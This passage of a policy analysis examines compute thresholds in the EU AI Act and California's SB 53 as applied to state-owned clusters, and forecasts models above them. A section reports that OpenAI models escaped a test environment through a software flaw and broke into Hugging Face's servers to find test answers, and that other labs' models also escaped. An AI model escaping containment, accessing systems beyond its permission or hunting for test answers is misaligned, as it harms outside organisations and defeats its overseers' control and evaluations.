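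China is the other exception, although its companies do most of the training there. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. If Colossus 2 has the 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s that Epoch expected in 2025, Horinger could still reach 10^26 FLOP in about a month.

### Ownership and location

A cluster's location determines which government can send officials to it. Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that even small states can enforce their rules on equipment within their borders, and that a host country could require an audit before a training run starts there. Norway already requires data centre operators to register and describe their capacity and workloads.

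The owner's home country also has a claim to jurisdiction over a cluster. According to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*, which cites the 2025 Oxford study, American companies run 87 AI cloud regions worldwide. Only 26 regions of any ownership are in the United States, so at least 61 of the American-run ones are abroad. Under the US Cloud Act of 2018, American police can get a warrant for data that an American company stores in another country. The act is for criminal investigations and gives AI regulators no right to training records, but Congress could create that right through the same jurisdiction over American companies.

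The Oxford researchers' strictest standard for sovereign compute requires domestic companies to run the data centres on a country's territory. ITPro reports that the United States, China and a handful of European countries meet it. The researchers looked only at large cloud companies, so they may have missed smaller local ones. Foreign involvement is also common among the state projects in the CNAS index. More than three-fifths of them name a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. However, the share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31 to 37% since April 2026.

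These ties help regulators where they exist, but some countries lack them. If the Abu Dhabi government trained a very large model on its Oracle cluster, an American company would have the usage records and American officials would have licensed the chips. JUPITER also uses American chips, but a European public body owns the machine and a German research centre runs it, so Washington has much less control over its daily use. China does not need an American operator and is less and less dependent on American chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed.

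### Government developers under the EU act

The EU AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, and its definition of a provider includes public authorities and agencies. A European ministry that released a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would have the same duties as a company. SK Telecom would also have these duties if it trained a successor to A.X K1 above that level and again let anyone download it.

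The EU AI Act's obligations depend on release. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, as well as models built and used only for scientific research. A developer that plans to sell a model must notify the Commission once it knows that training will pass 10^25 FLOP, but a state that trains the same model and keeps it does not have to.

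The act's preamble narrows this gap for civilian uses. A model counts as on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, unless the use is purely internal and does not affect people's rights. A tax office that trained its own model to choose whom to audit would therefore probably have to comply.

The act does not reach most military models. It exempts AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever runs them. The exemption covers finished systems and does not mention general-purpose models, but this makes little practical difference because an army that keeps a model to itself never places it on the market. The word "exclusively" matters more, because under the preamble the act would cover a system that a government used for both its army and its health service.

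### Public laboratories under American state laws

California's law requires any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish a report when it releases the model and to tell the state about serious safety incidents. If the developer and its affiliates together have yearly revenue above $500 million, it must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are the requirement most relevant to a laboratory that never releases its models.

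A state-funded laboratory could well fall below the revenue test. Suppose it receives $2 billion a year from a ministry and sells nothing. The act leaves open whether such a grant counts as gross revenue, and the laboratory's lawyers would surely argue that it doesn't. The laboratory could easily afford a run of 10^26 FLOP, which costs roughly $100 million at rental prices. California chose the revenue test to spare small companies. The test works for them because a company that can afford many such runs usually has large sales or a rich parent, but a state-funded laboratory can afford them with neither.

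New York and Illinois both exclude governments from their definition of a developer, so whether a national project has duties depends on its legal form. Humain, the Saudi state-backed company, could be a developer under these laws, but a Saudi ministry that trained an identical model could not. A telephone company such as SK Telecom, with yearly revenue many times $500 million, would face the full set of duties even though the state helped pay for its model.

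States can't directly regulate the federal government, so unless Congress decides otherwise, none of the three statutes covers the national laboratories that run some of the country's largest scientific computers. Foreign states are generally immune from suit in American courts, with an exception for commercial activity. The state laws therefore have little reach over a foreign government developer unless it acts like a company and sells its model to Americans.

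### Who could inspect a state-owned cluster

No international body has the right to inspect AI clusters the way nuclear inspectors can inspect the sites their agreements cover. The EU act lets the Commission ask a provider for documents and test its model, including through access to source code. Those powers concern models on the European market and do not entitle officials to enter a foreign government's data centre.

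Outsiders can estimate a cluster's size, as Epoch did at Horinger, but an inspector needs the operator's records or access to the machine to learn what its owner uses it for. American officials had the same problem with exported supercomputers in the 1990s.

Shared research clusters are easier to oversee than clusters a ministry runs for itself, because public supercomputing centres divide their time among projects and record how it is used, while a ministry has no customers and so no billing records. A run of 10^25 FLOP on JUPITER would take about 7 million chip-hours, which would be hard to overlook among ordinary research projects. The European Commission represents the EU in the public body that owns the machine and also enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. This gives it unusually good access to information, but also some reason to be lenient with a project it helped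 to fund.

A legislature could give its country's AI regulator the right to see those accounts, but the regulator would then be checking another arm of the same government, and officials could use secrecy laws to refuse access. Lehdonvirta and colleagues' idea of an audit before training has the same difficulty, because it relies on a host state that wants to restrain the developer.

A cluster that serves only a defence ministry has no billing records or shared accounts. If it runs on American chips, a reporting condition on the export licence might help a little. If the chips are Chinese, other governments would have to rely on their intelligence services, which rarely share information with a civilian AI regulator.

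## What threshold laws have caught and missed so far

Private companies have worked under two threshold laws long enough to expose some gaps. The EU's duties for models above 10^25 FLOP began to apply in August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke into another company's servers during a test, and California officials said the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. In December a co-founder of Anthropic said that most of the company's models from that year had used less compute than California's threshold. A lower compute threshold would probably close only the second gap.

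### Duties above each threshold

Under the EU act, the developer of a model above 10^25 FLOP must test it, including by attacking it as a hostile user would, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents to the Commission. These duties apply only if the model is released in Europe, so they may not cover all 12 developers in Epoch AI's count. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (Lidiard, Vereschak and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies have sometimes delayed releasing models there or not released them at all. The reasons may be unrelated to compute.

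Under California's statute, as reproduced in AGORA, meeting the compute threshold alone triggers fairly light duties, and also meeting the revenue test adds heavier ones.

| Occasion | Every developer above 10^26 operations | Extra duties above $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a new or substantially changed model | Publish contact details, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | Publish summaries of the risk assessments and their results, and the part outside evaluators played |
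| Critical safety incident | Report to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | None |
| Regular intervals | None | Review the published safety framework every year; send the state a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months |

A developer with little revenue can release a model above 10^26 operations without publishing any assessment of its dangers. Legislators weakened the bill to meet opponents' objections. According to a 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly, they removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue level at which a developer counts as large.

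Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. Unlike the EU act, SB 53 also doesn't require the company to give notice at that point, so the law produces no list of the companies it covers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, reported outside analysts' estimates that only a few models exceeded 10^26 when California adopted the law. The number of developers must have been small too, but nobody has published an official count.

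### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, two OpenAI models carried out about 17,600 hacking actions on the open internet. OpenAI had been testing the models' cybersecurity skills with their usual safety restrictions reduced or switched off. Only one of the models had been publicly released.

The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for an August hearing, describes how the models found a previously unknown flaw in the software connecting their test environment to the internet and used it to get out. They inferred that the test answers might be stored at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, and broke into its servers to look for them. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and OpenAI published an account on 21 July.

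Anthropic then reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. The models had reached the internet because the test environment was set up incorrectly. Meta disclosed similar escapes.

### Why the hack fell outside SB 53

State officials said that the hack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. That could refer to the harm the hack caused or to the compute used to train the models, since the act sets a minimum for each. A developer must report an incident only if it fits one of these descriptions:

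- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. The act counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or injury.
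- A frontier model uses deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and does so in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The act's harm requirement is the likelier reason. Legislators foresaw this kind of event, since the act names cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight as a danger. But they required a report only after a disaster, and the Assembly's paper mentions no injuries or billion-dollar losses at Hugging Face.

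The provision on deception fits the incident best, because it does not require anyone to be hurt. But the Assembly's account describes models exploiting a technical flaw, which is not obviously the same as deceiving OpenAI. OpenAI could also argue that the escape happened during a test of hacking skills, although that test was not meant to provoke an escape. A regulator who wanted a report could have made a case under this provision, but would have had trouble proving that the incident showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

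The compute threshold may have been a separate obstacle. All four descriptions concern frontier models, so a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations falls outside them regardless of the harm it causes. The act encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving smaller models. The Assembly's paper gives no training compute for either OpenAI model.

On 18 November, the state's Government Operations Agency released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report with advice from four outside experts. The announcement, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), refers to dozens of recent escapes from test environments and proposes wider incident reporting and stronger state powers. It does not identify the provision that excluded the OpenAI hack. Widening the reporting rules would make sense if the harm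 requirement excluded it, but the proposal doesn't establish that it did.

If the law's harm requirement was the reason California received no report, lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 or even 10^24 would not have helped. If both models were also below 10^26, the state would have to change both the harm requirement and the threshold to get reports.

The lack of a reporting duty made little difference to how soon the public learned of the hack. OpenAI published its account 12 days after the first hacking action, within the 15 days that SB 53 would have allowed for a confidential report. But Hugging Face had already found the intrusion, so OpenAI could not have kept it secret for long. A developer might feel less pressure to disclose a hack if its model broke into a company less likely to notice.

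California had other ways to act. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and later served OpenAI with a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November he sued the company, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of its poor security (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). A complaint about careless security need not depend on how much compute it took to train a model. But lawsuits come after the damage and depend on someone discovering it.

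According to Pho, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047, another Wiener bill, instead of vetoing it. But SB 1047 used the same compute threshold, so it would also have missed a smaller model.

### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but on 21 August it asked California to strengthen the law. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to call for changes. OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for possible serious incidents. It also wants stronger security throughout development to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

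The monitoring proposal would address a weakness that Anthropic's review exposed. SB 53's 15-day deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, but the incident rules do not require developers to look for incidents, so the deadline is of little use if a company can go months without checking its records. Anthropic found its three cases only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search.

OpenAI defines a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but it would not clearly cover a model that took over outside computers for their processing power without reading any private data. The OpenAI models also took over outside computers in July.

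As Constantin describes it, OpenAI's request would keep the 10^26 threshold. It would make developers report more of what frontier models do, but would not cover models trained with less compute.

### Frontier models below 10^26

In early December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the company's 2026 Claude models, including some at the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP. If he is right, the American state laws exclude some of the world's most advanced models from their definition of a frontier model.

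In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged a different problem, that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. It did not say what should happen if a leading company's best models fell below the threshold. Better training methods made such models likely eventually, but the act had been in force for less than a year.

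McCandlish gave no totals for individual models and did not explain how Anthropic counted operations. The counting method can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. If a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and another 3 × 10^25 on adjusting the model during reinforcement learning, the total is 9 × 10^25, just under California's threshold. But during reinforcement learning the model must also generate the answers that the developer grades, which might take another 5 × 10^25 operations. Counting those operations brings the total to 1.4 × 10^26, well over the threshold.

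SB 53 counts compute for reinforcement learning, but does not specify whether that includes generating the model's answers during training. It also does not mention the compute a larger model uses to generate training data for a smaller one. A company could therefore report a modest total for a model that depended on a much larger one. McCandlish's statements don't show that Anthropic did this, but his figure can't be compared with anyone else's without knowing how it was calculated.

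EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* gives the other figure in public discussion, about 10^27 FLOP for leading models, but cites no source and names no models. A run of that size would need about 320,000 of the chips in the first section's example for 90 days.

Both figures could be right. McCandlish said "most" models, so some Claude models could exceed 10^26, and other companies may use more compute than Anthropic. The 10^27 figure may also describe only the largest runs. The choice about reinforcement learning in the example above would not explain the difference alone, because it changes the total by about half and the two figures differ more than tenfold.

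McCandlish's statement is the best evidence so far that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP fails the sorting test. It is weaker evidence against the EU's threshold of 10^25, which a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP still exceeds. The statement also comes from Anthropic, which wants a lower threshold in federal law, but that threshold would cover more of Anthropic's own models as well as its competitors'.

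### The dispute over a threshold of 10^25

Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for federal safety rules. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to act because of the risk of biological attacks, widespread job losses and a loss of human control over AI. On 30 November David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the threshold would raise costs for smaller companies and independent developers. He argued that large laboratories could absorb those costs more easily, so the rules might protect them from competition.

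The cost of a training run limits how small these developers could be. By the first section's figures, a run of 10^25 FLOP cost $7 million to $12.5 million in 2024 and probably costs about half as much now. Many start-ups can spend several million dollars on one run, but few independent developers do, so Sacks's objection is stronger for start-ups than for individuals.

EconoTimes reports no estimate from Sacks of what the duties would cost, and the cost would depend on the law. A basic release report like California's would cost a start-up very little, while yearly audits and extensive testing could cost a good deal. Developers who offer models above 10^25 FLOP in Europe already have to meet the EU's requirements, so a similar American law would add most to the costs of developers who don't offer such models there. Congress could exempt companies with low revenue from the heavier duties,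 as the states do.

The harder disagreement is about models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Sacks considers them less capable than the systems safety rules are meant for, and points out that the proposed threshold is a hundred times below the 10^27 associated with leading models. McCandlish's statement implies that some models below 10^26 are frontier models. If so, raising the threshold to exempt start-ups would also exempt some of Anthropic's most capable models.

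Lowering the threshold also has a drawback, because regulators would receive reports on Anthropic's frontier models together with reports on ordinary models that used the same amount of compute. Goodman and colleagues had warned of a similar overlap between ordinary and dangerous uses of supercomputers. A threshold of 10^25 could still serve as a first filter, but regulators would have to do more sorting afterwards.

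### Limits of the first year's evidence

SB 53 has been in force for only 11 months, and its copies in New York and Illinois have not yet taken effect. The three state laws share the same compute threshold and similar duties, so even once all are in force, they will offer little evidence about how a different threshold would work. The EU act is the better comparison because its threshold differs, but its duties, its treatment of unreleased models and its regulator's powers also differ from those of SB 53.

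The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that SB 53 is meant to give governments better evidence about AI risks before they write stricter rules. By that standard, its first year looks disappointing from outside, because the incidents that led California to reconsider the law became public through companies' voluntary disclosures. The act may have produced useful information in private, since large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use. But California exempts those summaries and the incident reports from its public records law, so outsiders can't tell whether officials learned anything important from them.

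The state must publish its first summary of reported incidents in 2027, without naming the companies. A summary listing no incidents would be hard to interpret, because developers might have prevented serious accidents, failed to notice them, or correctly decided that their accidents did not meet the harm requirement for reporting.

It is hard to tell how much SB 53 changed what companies published, because the legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks before the law required them. The act now lets the state penalise a large company that abandons its framework, which may matter more when competition is fiercer or a company is short of money.

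This record does not show whether the laws can reach a national cluster. The developers in the July incidents were American companies with customers and reputations to protect, and two of them were based in San Francisco. A foreign ministry whose model broke into another organisation's servers would have much less reason to publish an account of it.

By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definition of a frontier model so that it applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". This will be the first formal test of updating a compute threshold. The department needs to know how much compute the leading models used, but SB 53 does not require developers to publish that number, even in their release reports. Unless companies volunteer their totals, officials will have to rely on outside estimates and on statements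 like McCandlish's.

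## Measurements of algorithmic progress and forecasts of models above the line

Developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of training compute, so it would not be surprising if Anthropic had trained frontier models with less than 10^26 FLOP, as McCandlish said. Most estimates put this improvement at threefold to twentyfold a year, with very wide margins of error. Meanwhile, more models cross the legal thresholds every year as budgets grow. A fixed threshold can therefore cover too many models and still miss dangerous ones.

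### Effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute buys. To measure a change in it, researchers ask how much compute the old methods would have needed to match the new ones. If a new method reaches the same test scores with a quarter of the compute, the efficiency gain is 4. Effective compute is the gain multiplied by the physical compute:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

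A run of 10^25 FLOP with the new method has an effective compute of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the amount the old method would need to match it. The laws count only the 10^25 FLOP actually used.

The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading, because much of the gain may come from better training data. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho prefers the term "software progress" to cover both algorithms and data. Ho also points out that the simple multiplication assumes a new method helps small and large runs by the same factor, which may not be true.

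### How researchers measure the gain

Most researchers estimate algorithmic progress from the training compute, release date and measured capability of existing models. They pick a capability level, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fit a line to those models' training compute over time. The slope gives the yearly gain. Other researchers fit a statistical model that relates compute, capability and time across all the AI models at once.

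Both methods lack data. Companies rarely disclose training compute, and new models soon answer nearly every question on any one test correctly, so no test stays useful long enough to show a trend. Extrapolating from only two models can give absurd results. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If that pace continued for a year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million.

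Statistical models avoid such accidents but need stronger assumptions. Ho helped to build one that assumed all companies had equally good methods at any given date. In fact, some companies have better methods than others, and the researcher Parker Whitfill argued that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the model's estimate.

The best-known estimate, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, is a gain of about threefold a year in pre-training for models from 2012 to 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applies the line-drawing method to models from 2023 to 2025. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to be able to halt AI development. MIRI researcher Aaron Scher found a median gain of 16-fold a year. An average weighted by his own judgement was about 60-fold, which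 would halve the compute needed every two months.

| Estimate | Stage of training | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 6×, or 10× and 20× by other methods | 2× to 50× for the main method |
| Scher, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 16× median; overall guess 20× | 2× to 200× |
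| Ho's overall judgement, 2026 | All training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

Scher's higher figures rest on few models. In a LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher agreed that leaving out closed models with unknown compute was a weakness, but expected it to make the estimate too low. Relying on benchmarks biases the estimate upward, because developers can train specifically for them and raise scores more than they improve the models' usefulness.

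A gain in algorithmic efficiency of several-fold a year is still a reasonable estimate. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b did much better on a broad knowledge test in 2025 than GPT-3 had five years earlier, with about the same training compute. Ho calculates from such comparisons that efficiency rose twofold to fivefold a year. A tenfold yearly gain is harder to accept, because it would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times as efficient as those of OpenAI's GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although the two designs are not very different.

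### Whether the gains depend on large runs

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain in pre-training efficiency that earlier work implied for 2012 to 2023. They tested key innovations from those years one by one in small training runs, and could explain less than a tenfold gain. Innovations tested in other studies added less than another factor of ten, leaving a factor of at least 220 unexplained.

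They then compared old and new designs at increasing scales, including the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the LSTM, an older network that reads text one word at a time. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10^15 FLOP of training and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16. If the trend continued to 10^23 FLOP, it would be more than 20,000 times as efficient. *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of the work, attributes most of the gains of the past decade to innovations like this, whose value grows with the size of the training run.

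This would help a compute threshold stay useful for longer. A developer with a small budget could copy the best methods and still get only part of the benefit, so dangerous capabilities would become achievable below the threshold more slowly than the headline estimates suggest. According to Ho, the experiments imply a gain of about 2.2-fold a year for runs of 10^23 FLOP.

But the largest experiment used about 10^18 FLOP, one ten-millionth of the EU threshold, and the researchers did not test improvements in data or post-training. Ho notes that capabilities rose in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than larger runs do. Small developers can use better data too, although its value may also grow with scale.

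### Falling prices

The cost of using AI has fallen faster than one would expect from most estimates of training efficiency. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) finds that the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

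That price is what a company charges to run a finished model, so it does not show how much compute went into training it. It also reflects better chips, competition and the company's profit margin. Chips explain little of the fall, since the computation a dollar buys grows only about 1.4-fold a year. Profit margins may explain more, because Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a given score can charge a premium until others catch up. The cost of that score falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. A company might also spend more on training to make a small model that is cheap to run, so the price could fall while training compute rose.

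Price estimates also vary with the test and the method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and about threefold on another. The paper's own estimate is that prices fall fivefold to tenfold a year at fixed performance. According to a LessWrong essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, that rate dropped to about threefold after comparing only open models, to limit the effect of competition, and removing the fall in hardware prices. The lower figure happens to match the 2024 estimate, but it mostly concerns the cost of running models, not of training them.

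*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tracked the posted prices of 3,208 models and found that prices, adjusted for quality, fell by about half each year. The cost of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, increased the text used per task faster than the price of text fell. Roodman and Bye's figure is much higher partly because they track the cheapest model for each score.

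### What rising efficiency does to a fixed threshold

If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a capability that first took C FLOP takes C ÷ g^t after t years. If efficiency triples each year, a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP takes about 10^25 after two years and a month. The compute required has then fallen from the American threshold to the European one, with no change to either law.

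| Yearly gain | Time for a tenfold fall | FLOP needed after three years for what once took 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3 years 4 months | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 3× | 2 years 1 month | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 10× | 1 year | 10^23 |
| 50× | 7 months | 8 × 10^20 |

The last row is implausible. Four Nvidia A100 chips could perform 8 × 10^20 FLOP in about a week, and nobody expects them to train a model that matches a frontier model from three years earlier. The fastest estimates probably describe short periods of catch-up, or gains that small training runs can't use.

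A threefold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency is enough to weaken a fixed compute threshold. President Biden set the 10^26 FLOP threshold just over three years ago, and a capability that needed that much compute then would now need about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. SK Telecom used roughly that amount to train A.X K1 on 1,536 chips or fewer, and Germany's JUPITER supercomputer could complete such a run in four days. These comparisons assume that a national team has the best methods available, which few do, so most teams will take longer to reach a given capability than these figures imply.

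The same gain also makes models just under the threshold stronger every year. A run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP is outside California's law now and will still be in 2029, but if algorithms improve threefold a year, the later model would have 27 times the effective compute. Illinois's first report on updating its law is due in January 2029. By then, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP when the governor signed the law would take about 6 × 10^24. Heim and Koessler expected better algorithms to weaken thresholds gradually, and a threefold yearly gain is gradual over the length of a training run, but it is fast compared with the time legislatures take to update laws.

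### Capability that training compute leaves out

Hooker's 2024 critique goes further than the point about ageing. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises her as calling thresholds shortsighted because they assume a stable relationship between training compute and capability and ignore what developers can do when a model runs. Developers now have several ways to make a model more capable than its training compute would suggest.

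In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one's outputs, so the small model benefits from the large one's training. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of Google's language model BERT with about 3% of its training compute. Researchers usually leave the large model's training compute out of the small one's total.

The EU's count is broader than most because it includes the computation used to generate synthetic data, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out. Even so, a small model trained on a large model's output may still fall below the threshold. Suppose a company has a large model that took 10^27 FLOP to train and uses a trillion parameters for each token. Generating a trillion tokens of training text with it takes two operations per parameter per token, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a model with 100 billion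 active parameters on that text takes six operations per parameter per token, or 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The total is 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the EU threshold, although the small model owes much of its ability to a training run that used a hundred times the threshold.

Distillation can't create a capability that no larger model has. The first developer to reach a new level still has to use the compute, and a law that covers that developer gives regulators some warning. Distillation is more useful to later developers, including a national project that can buy access to a foreign company's model and collect its answers.

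Reinforcement learning after pre-training has changed how much capability a model gains from each training operation. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI also found that the first reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer on some benchmarks. Ho estimates the efficiency gain at roughly tenfold on tests of science and mathematics. A law that adds pre-training and reinforcement learning operations into one total, as the state laws do, gives them equal weight regardless of how much capability each adds.

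A developer can also spend more compute each time the model answers, for example by having it reason for longer or try many answers and choose the best. Ansari suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in one that does this. None of the threshold laws Ansari examined imposes a duty on this use of compute.

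Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, identifies a partial limit on this route. If dangerous performance takes a lot of computation at run time, only the owners of large clusters can achieve it, and officials may already be watching them. This limit helps little when the owner is a state. Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring or restricting models in use and found none adequate against a capable state running its own model.

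The evidence supports Hooker's argument that the relationship between compute and capability is unstable, since even a twofold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency means the same number of operations produces a more capable model. There is less support for her doubts about whether compute matters at all, because more compute still gives a better model when the methods stay the same. But a threshold has to compare developers who use different methods in different years, and training compute is a weaker guide for that than it was in 2023.

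### Leaders and followers

Better methods help the largest developers as well as the small ones. In a 2023 paper, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown described an access effect, which lets more developers reach a given capability, and a performance effect, which lets each developer do more with the compute it has. A leader with ten times a follower's budget keeps that advantage when efficiency triples for both, so it should discover new capabilities first. If leaders remain above the threshold, regulators can learn about a danger from them before it spreads, and defenders have time to prepare.

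How long a follower takes to reach the leader's present level depends on how quickly its budget grows. If efficiency triples every year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute takes about two years on a fixed budget and about 15 months if it doubles its budget every year. Some observed lags are shorter. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures. Running a model takes much less hardware than training one, so this lag is better evidence of who can use a capability than of who can train a model that has it.

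By late 2026, followers had some clearly dangerous capabilities. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, used security patches that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The test supports the argument that capabilities are spreading, but it does not establish that GLM 5.3 was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

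The argument about leaders also assumes that they use their efficiency gains to build stronger models. They can instead use part of the gain to train with less compute, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-5. If McCandlish is right, several frontier models are already below the American threshold, so American regulators would not get the early warning. They also would not get it if a foreign ministry were the first developer to reach a dangerous capability.

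### Forecasts of models above 10^25 and 10^26

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will pass each threshold by 2028. They estimated the world's total AI compute for each year, took the share used to train released models, and divided that share among models of different sizes. They assumed that the total would grow about 4.1-fold a year and that training would take 40% of it in 2025 and 2026, and 30% afterwards.

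Kumar and Manning based their division of compute by model size on 296 models released between 2017 and 2023. In those years, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of all training compute. In 2023 the largest was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and models in that range used a total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. That was enough for two models of Gemini Ultra's size or 24 models a tenth as large, and there were actually 11 models in the range. Because the number of models depends so much on the size of the largest run, Kumar and Manning ran their simulation 1,000 times with different values and reported a range.

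| End of year | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 | Models above 10^27 | New that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) | 0 | 14 (7 to 25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) | 2 (0 to 5) | 15 (6 to 29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) | 10 (1 to 20) | 16 (7 to 31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | 27 (9 to 56) | 15 (7 to 35) |

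The first three counts are running totals of all models released so far, and each figure is a median with a 90% range. Epoch AI similarly forecasts that the number of models above 10^26 will rise from a few in 2025 to more than 200 by 2030. The number that regulators must deal with could be lower, because some developers will not release their models in Europe or the United States. It could also be higher if companies that modify a model take on duties of their own.

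Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the range it predicted. They had also used data from those years to build the method, so this was a weak test, and later counts are more informative. Epoch AI had found about 30 models above 10^25 by April 2025 and later 33, a total Rijo dates to June. There were 24 at the end of 2024, so if the pace of the first half of 2025 had continued, the year would have ended with about 42, close to the forecast of 45.

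Kumar and Manning's forecast for models above 10^26 looks a little high. Their median for the end of 2025 was seven, but only two public models had passed 10^26 by April, and outside analysts still counted only a few when California adopted its law in September. Their median for the end of 2026 is 24, which is hard to check without developers' totals, though McCandlish's statement suggests that one leading company has added fewer such models than its position would imply.

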